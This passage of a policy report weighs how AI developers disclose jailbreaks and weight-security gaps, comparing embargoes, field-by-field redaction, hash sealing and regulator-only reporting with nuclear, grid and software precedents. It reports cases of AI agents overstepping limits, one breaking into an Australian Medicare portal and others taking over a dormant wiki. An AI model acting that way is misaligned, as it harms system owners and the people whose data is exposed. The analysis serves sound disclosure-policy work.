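When a model's weights are published, the developer can't repair the copies people have downloaded, so publicity can't reduce *T* for those copies. By the formula, publishing a jailbreak for them would only add harm. The added harm may be small, though, because anyone who holds the weights can already retrain the model to stop refusing.

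### What this means for a weight-security gap

The gap in Report W is in one company's systems. Outsiders can't easily test for it, so an intruder could learn something new from a published description. The company's staff can usually make the repair, and in Report W they did so in five days, so publicity could have saved very little time. On every variable except one, the case for secrecy while the gap is open is stronger than it is for a jailbreak. The exception is that other developers may store their weights in the same way, but they too can be warned privately.

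The chance that a theft happens at all is a better measure here than the number of misuses per day, because one theft is enough and nobody can recall the stolen copy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance is 0.1% a day while the gap is secret and 2% a day once the route is public. Over a five-day repair, the total chance is about 0.5% with secrecy and 9.6% with publication. Even if publication cut the repair to two days, the chance would be about 4%, about eight times as high as with five days of secrecy.

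This assumes that the company acts quickly of its own accord. It may not, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Shapiro and Siegel describe the same problem at a chemical plant, whose owner will spend too little on security because the owner can expect to pay for repairs after an attack but not for all the illness and lost business in the surrounding area. Telling the owner privately about a weakness doesn't remove that problem, since the owner may already know and have decided that the repair costs too much.

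Publicity has made a difference in nuclear security. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC reviewed the threat that plants' guards must be able to defeat. According to Shapiro and Siegel, it left out certain weapons identified as a danger in intelligence assessments, because the industry thought them too expensive to defend against. They say published Government Accountability Office reports played a key role in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards. Electricity companies likewise began to take spare transformers seriously only after many articles about how long it would take to replace a destroyed one.

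These case histories don't show what would have happened without the publicity. They also concern expensive, long-standing weaknesses across a whole industry, whereas Report W describes one gap that took five days to close. The comparison is closer if many AI developers protect their weights badly for years because better protection would slow their research. The public would then have good reason to know about the general failure, and a report could describe it without explaining how to get into any particular company's systems.

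### Publishing that a flaw exists

The examples so far compare complete secrecy with publishing the method. A developer could also announce that a flaw exists, how serious it is and which product it affects, without publishing the method. Suppose this raised misuse from one case a day to two, because some attackers went looking for the flaw, and the resulting pressure cut the repair time from 60 days to 20. The total would be 40 cases, compared with 60 for secrecy and 100 for publishing the method. These numbers are also invented, and the announcement leads to the least misuse only if it creates substantial pressure. The software studies can't confirm that it would, because public notices of software flaws normally include technical details.

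An announcement would probably create some pressure, because customers and legislators don't need to know the method to ask why a repair is taking so long. Customers can also protect themselves in the meantime, for example by adding their own screening or keeping the model away from sensitive work. The formula leaves out that benefit, which exists even if the developer works no faster.

Even announcing that a safeguard has failed, without saying how, can help attackers, because it suggests that further effort may succeed. One more jailbreak of a weak model tells them little, but they learn more from a failure the stronger the safeguard is. A developer therefore has a reasonable case for briefly delaying the announcement when a strong safeguard still has no fix.

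The case for waiting is even clearer for the gap in Report W, but it largely disappears on day 5, provided that any rivals with the same gap have been warned. The public still has a reason to know after that. When Swire circulated his paper on a mailing list in 2004, the security specialist Dave Aitel objected to his claim that computer security and physical security have no necessary differences. Aitel (2004) asked whether Swire would know if somebody had hacked him that day, and then asked, "Do you know if I stole your chair today?" Unlike a stolen chair, copied weights are still where the developer left them. A company that has closed a gap may therefore not be certain that nobody used it, and people whom a stolen model could harm have reason to learn that the weights were exposed.

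## How would delayed or redacted reports on AI safeguards work?

A developer that finds a weakness can delay its report, redact it, or do both. Someone has to set a rule for when an embargo ends and decide field by field what to redact. The NRC's rule on uncorrected weaknesses is one way to decide when an embargo ends, but it suits Report W much better than Report J.

### When is a weakness corrected?

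The NRC keeps an uncorrected weakness secret and, after the repair, considers how disclosure would affect plants with similar systems. Under that rule, the developer in Report W would publish nothing until it closed the gap on day 5. It would then privately warn any rivals that might store their weights the same way, and publish once they had checked. The repair is a definite event because it is complete only when the wrong people can no longer reach the weights.

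Report J has no such event, because the method still works some of the time after day 20. If "corrected" means that the method never works, the report could stay secret for as long as anyone uses the model. If any repair counts, the developer could publish a method that still produces dangerous answers.

A better test is whether the safeguard again does what the developer claimed before the model's release. If the developer claimed that its safeguards would stop at least 99% of attempts with any known method, a fix that stops 80% would leave Report J uncorrected. The classifier that Anthropic built after the suspension of Fable 5 would pass, at least by Anthropic's own measurement. The claim has to come from before the jailbreak, because otherwise the developer could lower its standard to match its fix. Someone other than the developer should run the test and try variations on the method,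 since a classifier may learn to recognise one wording and miss another.

The NRC's second step causes more trouble. If the method in Report J also works on other companies' models and publication has to wait until all of them fix their models, the slowest company determines the date, and a company that ignored the warning could delay publication indefinitely. The problem is worse for models with published weights, because nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

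Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. A single embargo for all developers would remove the advantage of making repairs slowly. The embargo would also have to disregard copies that nobody can repair, because otherwise it would never end.

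### Three ways to end an embargo

Researchers who find software flaws typically give the affected company 90 days before they publish, according to Tech Brew. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) applies a version of this to flaws that its models find in other people's software. Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is sooner. The policy then adjusts the timing:

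- A maintainer (someone who looks after a program) who is making progress can ask for another 14 days.
- If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible extension of seven more.
- If a maintainer doesn't reply within 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and to publish when the deadline passes.
- After a patch, Anthropic generally waits 45 days before it publishes full technical details, so that users can install the patch first.

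The policy promises details when a patch appears but delays full technical details for 45 days. The security company VulnCheck has complained that these two passages seem to contradict each other, but they are consistent if the first release is only a summary.

These terms don't fit AI safeguards well. Nobody needs 45 days to install a new classifier on a hosted model, but a partial fix is a different reason to delay the report, and that reason has no natural time limit. The table compares three possible rules, assuming the embargo covers the whole report and starts on day 0.

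| Rule | Report J | Report W |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline of 90 days | Public on day 90, even if the method still works | Public on day 90, 85 days after the repair |
| 90 days, renewable for stated reasons | Public on day 90 unless the developer can justify a renewal | Public on day 90 unless a rival still has the same gap |
| Release on repair | Public when the fix meets the agreed standard, which may never happen | Public on day 5, or once rivals have checked their systems |

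A fixed deadline is the hardest to evade, and it gives developers a reason to finish a fix in time. But it can also cause harm for no benefit. Tech Brew describes a 2015 dispute over Google's strict 90-day policy, after Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix. The objection is stronger for a jailbreak that draws out instructions for a biological weapon, because if the developer missed the deadline, a working method would become public. No amount of pressure on developers seems worth that, so a fixed deadline should not cover the method.

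Renewals avoid this problem, but a developer could keep asking for them. Software practice limits this by keeping extensions short and requiring progress. A renewal for Report J could require the developer to state what work remains, what an attacker could still do with the method, and when it expects to finish. Someone outside the company would have to approve it, and the public could at least learn how many renewals the developer had received. The NRC's rule has no equivalent step.

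Publishing a report once the repair is done suits Report W, because the company can finish the work in days. For Report J, the same rule would reward the developer for delaying the repair. An outer limit would help. The developer would publish when the repair was done or on day 90, whichever came first. After that, only the method could stay secret, and that secrecy would have to be renewed.

Anthropic could apply the same combination to its biology bounty, which at present sets no date for publishing anything.

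### Early warnings under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software products, separates the deadline for telling the authorities from the decision to tell anyone else. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must notify a national computer-security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send them an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. The Act set 11 September 2026 as the start date for these duties.

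The national team normally passes the notice without delay to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is sold. Article 16 lets it wait on justified cybersecurity grounds, for instance while the manufacturer and whoever found the vulnerability are coordinating disclosure, but only as long as strictly necessary. The team must immediately tell ENISA that it is waiting, why, and when it expects to share the notice.

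In particularly exceptional cases, even ENISA at first receives only general information about the product and the exploit. The manufacturer has to indicate one of three grounds:

- attackers are known to have exploited the flaw only in that one country
- sharing the notice would harm that country's essential interests
- sharing it would itself create an imminent and high cybersecurity risk

The Act probably wouldn't cover Report J or Report W, because nobody is known to have exploited either weakness and the Act deals mainly with products rather than purely online services. Its procedure for delays is still a useful model. The manufacturer can ask for a delay, but a public body decides and must give its reasons to another public body. A developer seeking to renew an embargo on Report J could face the same procedure.

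While the law was being prepared, security specialists objected that early notices would create a collection of unpatched flaws that spies and criminals would want to steal. Staged reporting reduces this risk but does not remove it, because an early warning can alert officials without explaining the exploit, and the most detailed report comes after a remedy exists. An AI law could go further and let developers leave the jailbreak method out of the first two notices.

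### The Medicare portal

A 2026 breach in Australia is an example of delayed reporting with no rule governing the delay. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents that the government later released. The table uses Australian dates and takes the date of the public announcement from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

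| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
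| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

Albanese dates the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States. By his count, 84 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for most of that time, so no disclosure rule could have shortened that part of the delay. It found the breach while searching old records after the attack on Hugging Face. Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it.

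OpenAI said it waited 29 days, from 12 August to 10 September, because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Security concerns can't justify that month of silence. An embargo keeps a flaw secret while its owner repairs it, but here the owner didn't know about the flaw. OpenAI's email said the model had sent instructions to the server through the public reporting page without a password, so other intruders might have done the same. The agency took the portal offline five days after the email arrived. If the agency had received the warning on 12 August and reacted at the same speed, the portal would have been offline by 17 August. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had read patients'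 records, but OpenAI could not know what another intruder might do.

OpenAI also sent the warning to a mailbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian-language article relaying the Australian broadcaster ABC, quotes Assistant Minister Andrew Charlton as saying that a report should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was none of these. Government sources thought the company was unlikely to have broken existing Australian law.

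Reporting quickly can conflict with reporting completely, which is why OpenAI waited. When Singapore asked for faster warnings in October, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* that some governments want a deep analysis first and others want to know "as soon as we know". He promised immediate notice once OpenAI was confident that an incident had occurred, but he set no deadline. Staged reports like those in the Cyber Resilience Act would satisfy both kinds of government, since a company can send a short warning first and a full analysis later.

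The Australian government also wanted some delay. On 18 September, three days after the portal went offline, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. Staff were still searching the logs for signs of a wider intrusion, and Bot Mutiny reports that the agent had reached four government systems, so a pause of a few days was reasonable. But officials also worried that OpenAI would make an announcement before the government was ready. A breach can embarrass both the victim and the company that caused it, so a request for delay still needs an independent check even when both support it.

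OpenAI introduced its own deadlines on 16 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes three tracks. OpenAI will publish incidents that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, particularly those that involve third parties, can take longer. The Medicare breach involved a third party, so it could have fallen into this third track, which has no deadline. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI intends to inform the public even before it has finished investigating or reducing the problem. That is a stronger promise than disclosing an incident only after it is fixed, but OpenAI decides which track each case belongs in.

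OpenAI had reason to want clearer criteria. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the EU code OpenAI has signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event. Such deadlines are of little use if the company can decide which events they cover.

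### What to publish, field by field

An embargo can cover only part of a report, so the table treats each field in Reports J and W separately. "At once" means within a few days of the developer confirming the weakness.

| Field | Report J | Report W | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists | At once | After the repair on day 5, once rivals have had time to check | Attackers already expect jailbreaks, but they don't expect an open gap at a particular company |
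| Date | At once | With the first notice | It gives attackers little, and readers need it to time the repair |
| System affected | At once | The company's name with the first notice; withhold the storage system | Customers in J can protect themselves, but outsiders can do nothing about the storage in W |
| Severity | One overall rating at once; separate marks after the fix meets the standard | One overall rating with the first notice | The separate marks could help an attacker estimate the effort needed |
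| How it works | Withhold the exact method; publish the general type of technique after the fix meets the standard | Withhold the route; publish the general cause after rivals have checked | This is most of what an attack needs |
| State of the fix | At once, with an update on day 20 | With the first notice | Customers in J need to know whether to keep their own protections |
| Compensatory measures | At once for limits that customers will notice; withhold the rest | A general description with the first notice; withhold details of measures still in use | Details would show an intruder what remains in the way |

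The first notice on Report J could then be short: "A researcher has found a jailbreak that works on many dangerous biology questions. It affects our main public model. We rate it high and have not yet fixed it. Businesses that use the model for laboratory work should keep their own screening in place." On day 20 the developer would add that a fix had reduced the problem but not removed it, without saying how often the jailbreak still worked or on which questions.

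Even this short notice prompts people to look for the jailbreak if it is published before any fix exists. A developer whose safeguards have withstood long testing could reasonably delay the notice until the first fix, but only up to a short limit such as 14 days. In Report J, the notice would then appear on day 14, six days before the partial fix. The developer would still have to privately warn business customers in biology if it knew who they were.

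Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) made similar decisions about real test results in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested eight models with published weights against known jailbreak techniques. It published its scoring rubric, each model's overall result and the broad types of attack. It withheld the exact prompts, templates and code, which it kept for authorised auditors and researchers to inspect under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm.

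That standard is sensible for the method in Report J, where one capable reader could do enormous damage. Applied to every field in a report, it would justify withholding almost anything, since someone can always imagine a reader for whom a date is the missing clue. Maple and colleagues avoided this problem by also asking whether information is what attackers lack. That test clearly doesn't justify withholding the date of Report J.

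### How much a severity rating reveals

A rating is useful only if different people would give the same one. For *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had outside experts check 198 reports of software flaws that Anthropic's model had found and rated. The experts gave the same severity as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Agreement would have been lower if the experts had rated the flaws without seeing the model's ratings, and jailbreaks may be harder to rate than software flaws. Still, a scale with four or five levels seems coarse enough for assessors to use consistently.

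A developer could publish its own severity rating beside an independent one. Anthropic does something similar for software flaws. Its public list of findings shows Claude's rating, the reviewing security firm's rating and, if there is one, the maintainer's. If a developer rated Report J "medium" and an outside expert rated it "critical", customers would at least see the disagreement, and neither rating would reveal the method.

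The opposite objection is that a public rating can mislead. Maple and colleagues withheld each model's results for particular kinds of harm partly because their automated judge made too many errors. They adopted a member organisation's suggestion that results this sensitive should appear only with margins of error. For Report J, a developer that hasn't finished testing could label its rating provisional. Waiting for a precise rating would leave customers without a warning when they most need one.

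### Piecing details together

Several individually harmless releases can be harmful in combination. Suppose the notice on Report J mentions only biology questions and a partial fix. A month later, the developer writes in a technical report that it has retrained the classifier that reads long conversations. The researcher then gives a talk about the dangers of role-play. An attacker who has followed all three knows to try role-play in a long conversation about biology. Each author removed the method from their own account without checking it against the other two.

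The NRC requires a check, before a document leaves the SGI category, that it can't be combined with public information to reveal protected details. AI developers could do the same if one person kept a log of everything public about each weakness. That person couldn't control what outsiders write, but a disclosure agreement could keep the researcher who reported the weakness from revealing the general type of technique until the fix meets the standard. Such an agreement would be far narrower than a permanent NDA.

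Statistics can also reveal withheld details. Maple and colleagues tested eight models on eleven kinds of harm. They published results for each model across all harms, and for each harm across all models, but not for the 88 combinations of model and harm. A reader can learn that weapons questions produced a large increase in unsafe answers under attack, and which models were weak overall, without learning which model gives the most help with weapons. This protection weakens when an average is extreme. If eight equally tested models gave unsafe answers to 90% of weapons questions on average, every one of them must have done so at least 20% of the time. The actual average under attack, across all harms, was under 19%, which is low enough to reveal almost nothing about any single model.

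AI systems have also made small clues more useful to attackers. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks on patched software when given only a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the change that fixed it. Each attack would once have taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. The comparison with jailbreaks is imperfect, because a public change to open-source code shows exactly what was wrong, whereas AI developers don't publish changes to their classifiers. But people who redact reports should now assume that a reader with a capable model can do more with a fragment than the redactors could themselves.

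### Does naming the company help attackers?

American electricity regulators have already argued over whether to name utilities that violate cybersecurity standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) enforces these standards for the power grid under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). For years, NERC's public penalty notices described a utility's violations but hid its name. People then began requesting the names under the Freedom of Information Act. Each name they obtained could be matched with a description of that utility's weaknesses, which was worse than publishing either alone.

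In August 2019 the staff of both bodies proposed to reverse the arrangement. A public cover letter would name the utility, the standard it had violated and the size of the penalty, while other details would stay confidential. Supporters of disclosure wanted the public to know which companies were failing to protect the grid. Opponents argued that the names alone would direct attackers to weak utilities. In September 2020 the staff sided with the opponents and went further than the old practice by keeping the whole filing confidential. NERC stopped publishing even the redacted versions.

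The public therefore ended up with less information than it had before the proposal. The staff could have dealt with the danger of naming utilities more narrowly, because that danger depends on timing. Naming a utility before it has fixed a weakness helps an attacker choose a target. Once the utility has corrected the violation, publishing its name and the size of the penalty mostly helps its customers and regulators judge its conduct. Some risk remains because a careless utility may have other weaknesses, but the same reasoning would justify keeping every company's poor record secret.

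Knowing the name of the company with the weakness helps attackers less in AI than it does with utilities. An attacker may have no idea which of thousands of utilities is weak, but there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, all of them famous and already under attack. Naming the developer in Report J gives almost no help to an attacker who can test every major model in an afternoon, and the warning is useless to customers without the name. Report W is closer to the utility case, so the developer's name should be withheld until day 5.

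Anthropic's list of software flaws reverses the approach in the table above, showing a flaw's severity early and hiding the name of the affected program until the disclosure period ends. This works because the flaws are spread over 680 projects, so knowing that a critical flaw exists somewhere gives an attacker little direction. The NRC names the plant but gives only a broad severity category, such as "greater-than-Green." In each case, a redactor can hide whichever fact would most narrow an attacker's search.

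A developer might object that naming companies in reports punishes candour, since the company that tests most thoroughly will find and publish the most weaknesses. This is a serious problem for a voluntary system. Legally requiring all developers to report would reduce it. So would publishing how much testing each developer had done, because readers could then tell a company with weak safeguards from one that had tested more.

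Lehane said that OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether it names them. That is fair to a small business that did nothing wrong, but less suitable for a government agency, whose users also have a claim to know that somebody broke in.

### Sealing a report with a hash

Delay and redaction require readers to trust that the company isn't rewriting the hidden part. A cryptographic hash reduces the trust they need. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the string.

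The developer in Report J could use one as follows:

1. On day 20 it completes the full report, computes the hash and publishes the string alongside its public notice.
2. It keeps the report secret until the embargo ends.
3. When it releases the report, anyone can compute the hash again. If the strings match, the report is the one that the developer sealed on day 20.

The file must be hard to guess. If it contained only the name of one of 12 developers and one of four severity levels, an attacker could compute all 48 possible hashes and see which one matched. Adding a long string of random characters to the file prevents this.

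Anthropic used this method in April 2026. Carlini and colleagues wanted to describe flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found in other people's software, but maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. So the researchers published 15 hashes of reports and attack programs, including attacks on web browsers and a way past a phone's lock screen. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of telling the affected party about the flaw. The list doesn't include the notification dates, so readers can't work out from it when each document is due.

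The company later built a much larger public list, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). By then Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Many of the unpatched flaws may have been reported recently, so the figure doesn't show how often maintainers miss the deadline. Each entry begins as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings after it tells the maintainer about the flaw, and adds the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to download the original file for a finding and check it against the hash.

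A hash shows only that the company had a particular file when it published the hash. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that it proves nothing about the file's contents, which "could be empty", so a report could already be false when the company seals it. The dates on Anthropic's list also come from the company's own records, and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. An outside service that records when it received each hash would fix the dating problem.

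A company can also leave a file sealed. About three weeks after Anthropic's list went online, VulnCheck complained that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline and were still hidden. The 45-day wait may explain some of them. Under Anthropic's rules, if it withdraws a finding before publication, the hash and date stay on the list but Anthropic never has to open the file. There are innocent reasons to withdraw a finding, and in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reports were duplicates. Anthropic has little to gain from hiding a file about a flaw in somebody else's software, but a developer would have much more to gain from hiding an embarrassing report on its own safeguards.

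Hashes would be most useful in a dispute about who knew what. Amazon could have published a hash of its report on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 without revealing the technique. If the report later became public, readers could check that it was the original and compare it with Anthropic's first statement, which didn't mention the code that exploited a flaw. But a hash wouldn't force anyone to release the report, so the public would still depend on someone who had a copy or the power to demand one.

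## If only the regulator is told, who checks the regulator?

Under regulator-only disclosure, the developer in Report J would send a public authority everything, including the method, and the public would hear nothing about the case. The regulator could also have the power to demand more information. California, New York and Illinois already treat the few incidents they cover in much the same way. This can work well if the regulator is competent and conscientious, but outsiders have no direct way of knowing whether it is.

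### The case for telling only the regulator

The best argument for regulator-only disclosure is that it should produce better reports. When a report will be published, the developer's lawyers have reason to cut anything that attackers, competitors, journalists or potential litigants could use. In a confidential report to the regulator, the developer can include the exact prompt, the repairs that failed and the things its engineers still don't understand. It can also report sooner, because its early mistakes won't appear in the press.

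In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) add that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. They propose differential disclosure, which means sending different information to different recipients. Government bodies would receive everything. Other developers and independent experts would learn about risks, harms and safeguards, but not about how the developer built the model, which involves many of its trade secrets. A developer could also tell only some government bodies about a dangerous capability.

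Ortega's national security regime has fewer recipients. A developer would telephone or email one government agency to describe the incident, its effects and the developer's response. The agency could then demand logs, technical documents and some access to the model's internal workings. If it found a cause, it could order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

| | Kolt and colleagues | Ortega |
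|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak in Report J | Government, participating developers and independent experts | One agency, within 24 hours, if it weakens a claim in the national security case |
| The gap in Report W | The same three groups, or government alone, depending on how the developer classifies it | The agency, if the national security case makes a claim about weight security |
| How the developer trained the model | Government | The agency, if it needs this for an investigation |
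| The developer's name | Government; the developer may remove it from other copies | The agency |
| The public | Not a recipient | Not a recipient |

Differential disclosure would solve one problem with Report J, since rivals with the same flaw would hear about it. But Kolt and colleagues would share reports only with developers that contribute their own. Although that gives developers a reason to join, one that stays out may keep a vulnerable model on the market, and the people endangered by the model have no say in whether its developer joins.

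Report W is harder to classify under the scheme. Kolt and colleagues would send lists of known flaws in software and hardware components only to governments. They would send the results of penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a company's systems, to governments, rivals and experts. The same gap could appear in both the lists and the test results, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap.

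Ortega works through a case much like Report J. An attacker uses a new jailbreak to get past a classifier and prepare deceptive messages to employees of the electricity grid. The developer notifies the agency six hours after discovering the attack. Twenty days later, with the danger contained, the agency obtains the attacker's full exchanges with the model and identifies which parts of the prompts defeated the classifier. It then writes new prompts that would also have worked and orders developers to test future models against them before release. A regulator that did this for Report J would provide much of the protection people hope to get from publication.

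Developers may still hold back when reports are secret, because the regulator may be the reader they fear most. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) examined nine American industries in which failures can be dangerous and found that reporting systems rarely try both to learn from incidents and to punish the companies responsible, because the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reports. They consider the Aviation Safety Reporting System the best example of a voluntary system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, handed it over to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and can promise anonymity. A regulator that can order a repair should therefore expect less candour than NASA gets, and will need legal duties and inspections to make up for it.

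### What the regulator needs

According to Kolt and colleagues, a government body that receives these reports must be able to understand them and keep secrets, must have the staff and legal authority to act, and must be independent enough to act impartially.

The NRC has far more expertise and authority than the state offices that receive AI reports. Its investigators can interview a plant's staff and read the plant's operating logs, and the agency can order a reactor to shut down. Ortega recounts that the NRC stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

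California's Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for and responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. SB 53 doesn't give it inspectors at AI companies or the power to order a repair. The Attorney General enforces the law by asking a court for civil penalties. Suppose the law did cover Report J, and the developer told the office on day 20 that it had partly fixed the jailbreak. The office would have to trust the developer's account or find somebody else to test the fix.

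Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers and enough staff to use them, probably with help from outside auditors. They expect the federal government to lead on national security because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy. They argue that if a report stays in a state office with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that an institution that can receive reports may still be unable to act on them, and advises governments to develop both abilities together. This warning is sound, though the Forum's members would have to file the reports and have an interest in keeping their duties narrow.

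The federal government showed a different weakness in June 2026. The Commerce Department had the power to take Claude Fable 5 off the market within hours, but no other agency had to review its decision. Expertise isn't enough either, since the NRC had plenty when it kept the Erwin spill and parts of the Oconee file from the public. Expert regulators can also be slow. A serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975 didn't lead to new fire-safety rules until 1980, and an AI developer replaces its models many times in five years.

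Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid seeking reports that would make them look bad. An office that has told legislators AI safeguards are improving has little reason to look for evidence that they aren't. If it keeps all the reports it receives secret, few people will notice that it has stopped asking for them.

Aviation partly avoids this by dividing the work. The FAA makes the rules, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which has no rulemaking power, investigates accidents and reaches findings the FAA doesn't control. A similar investigator for AI would have no regulatory decisions of its own to defend, so it could more easily conclude that the regulator had known about Report J and done too little.

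### A store of unfixed weaknesses

A regulator that receives full reports will soon hold working jailbreaks and details of open security gaps from every developer it oversees. An intruder could then get all of this by breaking into the regulator, without having to break into a dozen companies.

Something close to this happened to the US government in 2024, when intruders got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Companies used the tool to send the government their security arrangements under an anti-terrorism programme. It was run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American computer networks. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* dates the intrusion to 23–26 January 2024. The system held details of dangerous chemicals and how companies stored them, analyses of sites' vulnerabilities, and security plans that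 could describe fences, locks and alarms. It also held personal details of people the government had checked for terrorist links.

CISA (2024) told the companies in a letter that the intruder had installed a program on an Ivanti network device to run commands remotely, and had used it several times over two days. Investigators found no sign that the intruder had got past that device or taken any data. CISA had encrypted the files, and the intruder didn't have access to the keys. CISA still warned the companies that somebody might have seen their information.

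There is therefore no public evidence that the intruder read any security plans, and encryption may be why. But the agency that advises others on network security failed to keep an intruder off a device connected to one of its most sensitive systems. An AI regulator should expect similar intrusions.

The companies also had to wait almost five months for an official warning. CISA detected the intrusion on 26 January and dated its letter 20 June. Recorded Future News first reported the intrusion in March, and CISA then confirmed that it had taken two systems offline, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* describes the June notice as the agency's first official disclosure. A plant manager who relied on official notices would not have known until June that an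 outsider might have read an analysis of the plant's weak points.

The submissions dated from June 2007 to July 2023, so some of the material at risk was more than 16 years old. An AI regulator could keep much less. It could delete a jailbreak method once the developer's repair had passed an independent test. Or it could leave the method with the developer, send inspectors to read it there, and keep only a hash to detect any changes to the file. The second approach would suit a regulator with inspectors at each company, as the NRC has at nuclear plants. A state office without inspectors would have to store the method itself or do without it.

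### What totals can show

From 2027, California's annual summaries will give legislators anonymised totals. Because there are so few large developers, these totals will tend either to let readers guess which company a figure refers to or to contain very little information.

Suppose six developers have to report, and a summary shows that they reported four serious jailbreaks in a year and took an average of 40 days to fix them. All four jailbreaks might have come from one developer or from four different ones. Three of the fixes might have taken three or four days each and the fourth 150. A legislator couldn't tell from the summary whether the whole industry was slow or one company had neglected one dangerous flaw.

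Adding detail to the summary helps only until it identifies a developer. If only one of the six developers publishes its model weights, mentioning that a jailbreak affected a model with published weights would identify that company. Developers can also infer more than the public can. A company that filed three of the four reports would know that its five competitors had filed only one between them. Kolt and colleagues warn that readers may recognise an unnamed developer from the tests that a report describes.

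A total of zero would be especially hard to interpret. The safeguards might have held all year, developers might have missed failures, or the failures might have fallen outside the legal definition, as Report J does in California.

Arnold and Llerena would let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that the law doesn't punish those that look hardest for problems. The aim is reasonable, but anonymity does little for security once a developer has fixed a jailbreak. A state could instead publish how many serious weaknesses each company reported, how long its slowest repair took and how much testing it did. If a state insists on industry-wide figures, the slowest repair time and the number of weaknesses still open after 90 days would be more useful than an average.

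### Substitutes for public scrutiny

When the public can't read the reports, other people can check the regulator on the public's behalf. The table assumes that the law requires the developer to report the jailbreak in Report J and that the regulator keeps the report secret.

| Check | What it could do about Report J | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to legislators | A committee learns that the fix is only partial and asks what the regulator is doing about it | Members may lack time or expertise, and they can't tell voters what they learned |
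| Inspector general, an independent auditor within the government | Checks whether the regulator tested the fix or just believed the developer | The audit may come long after the decision |
| Court review | A judge reads the report in private and orders the release of harmless parts | Somebody has to know that the report exists and pay for a lawsuit |
| Cleared outside experts | They try variations of the jailbreak on the repaired model | Whoever selects the experts may choose agreeable ones |
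| Protected whistleblowers | An employee reveals to an official that the jailbreak still works on day 200 | Somebody has to risk a career |
| Public count of withheld reports | Anyone can see that the regulator has withheld a high-severity report for 200 days | The count can't show whether the secrecy is justified |

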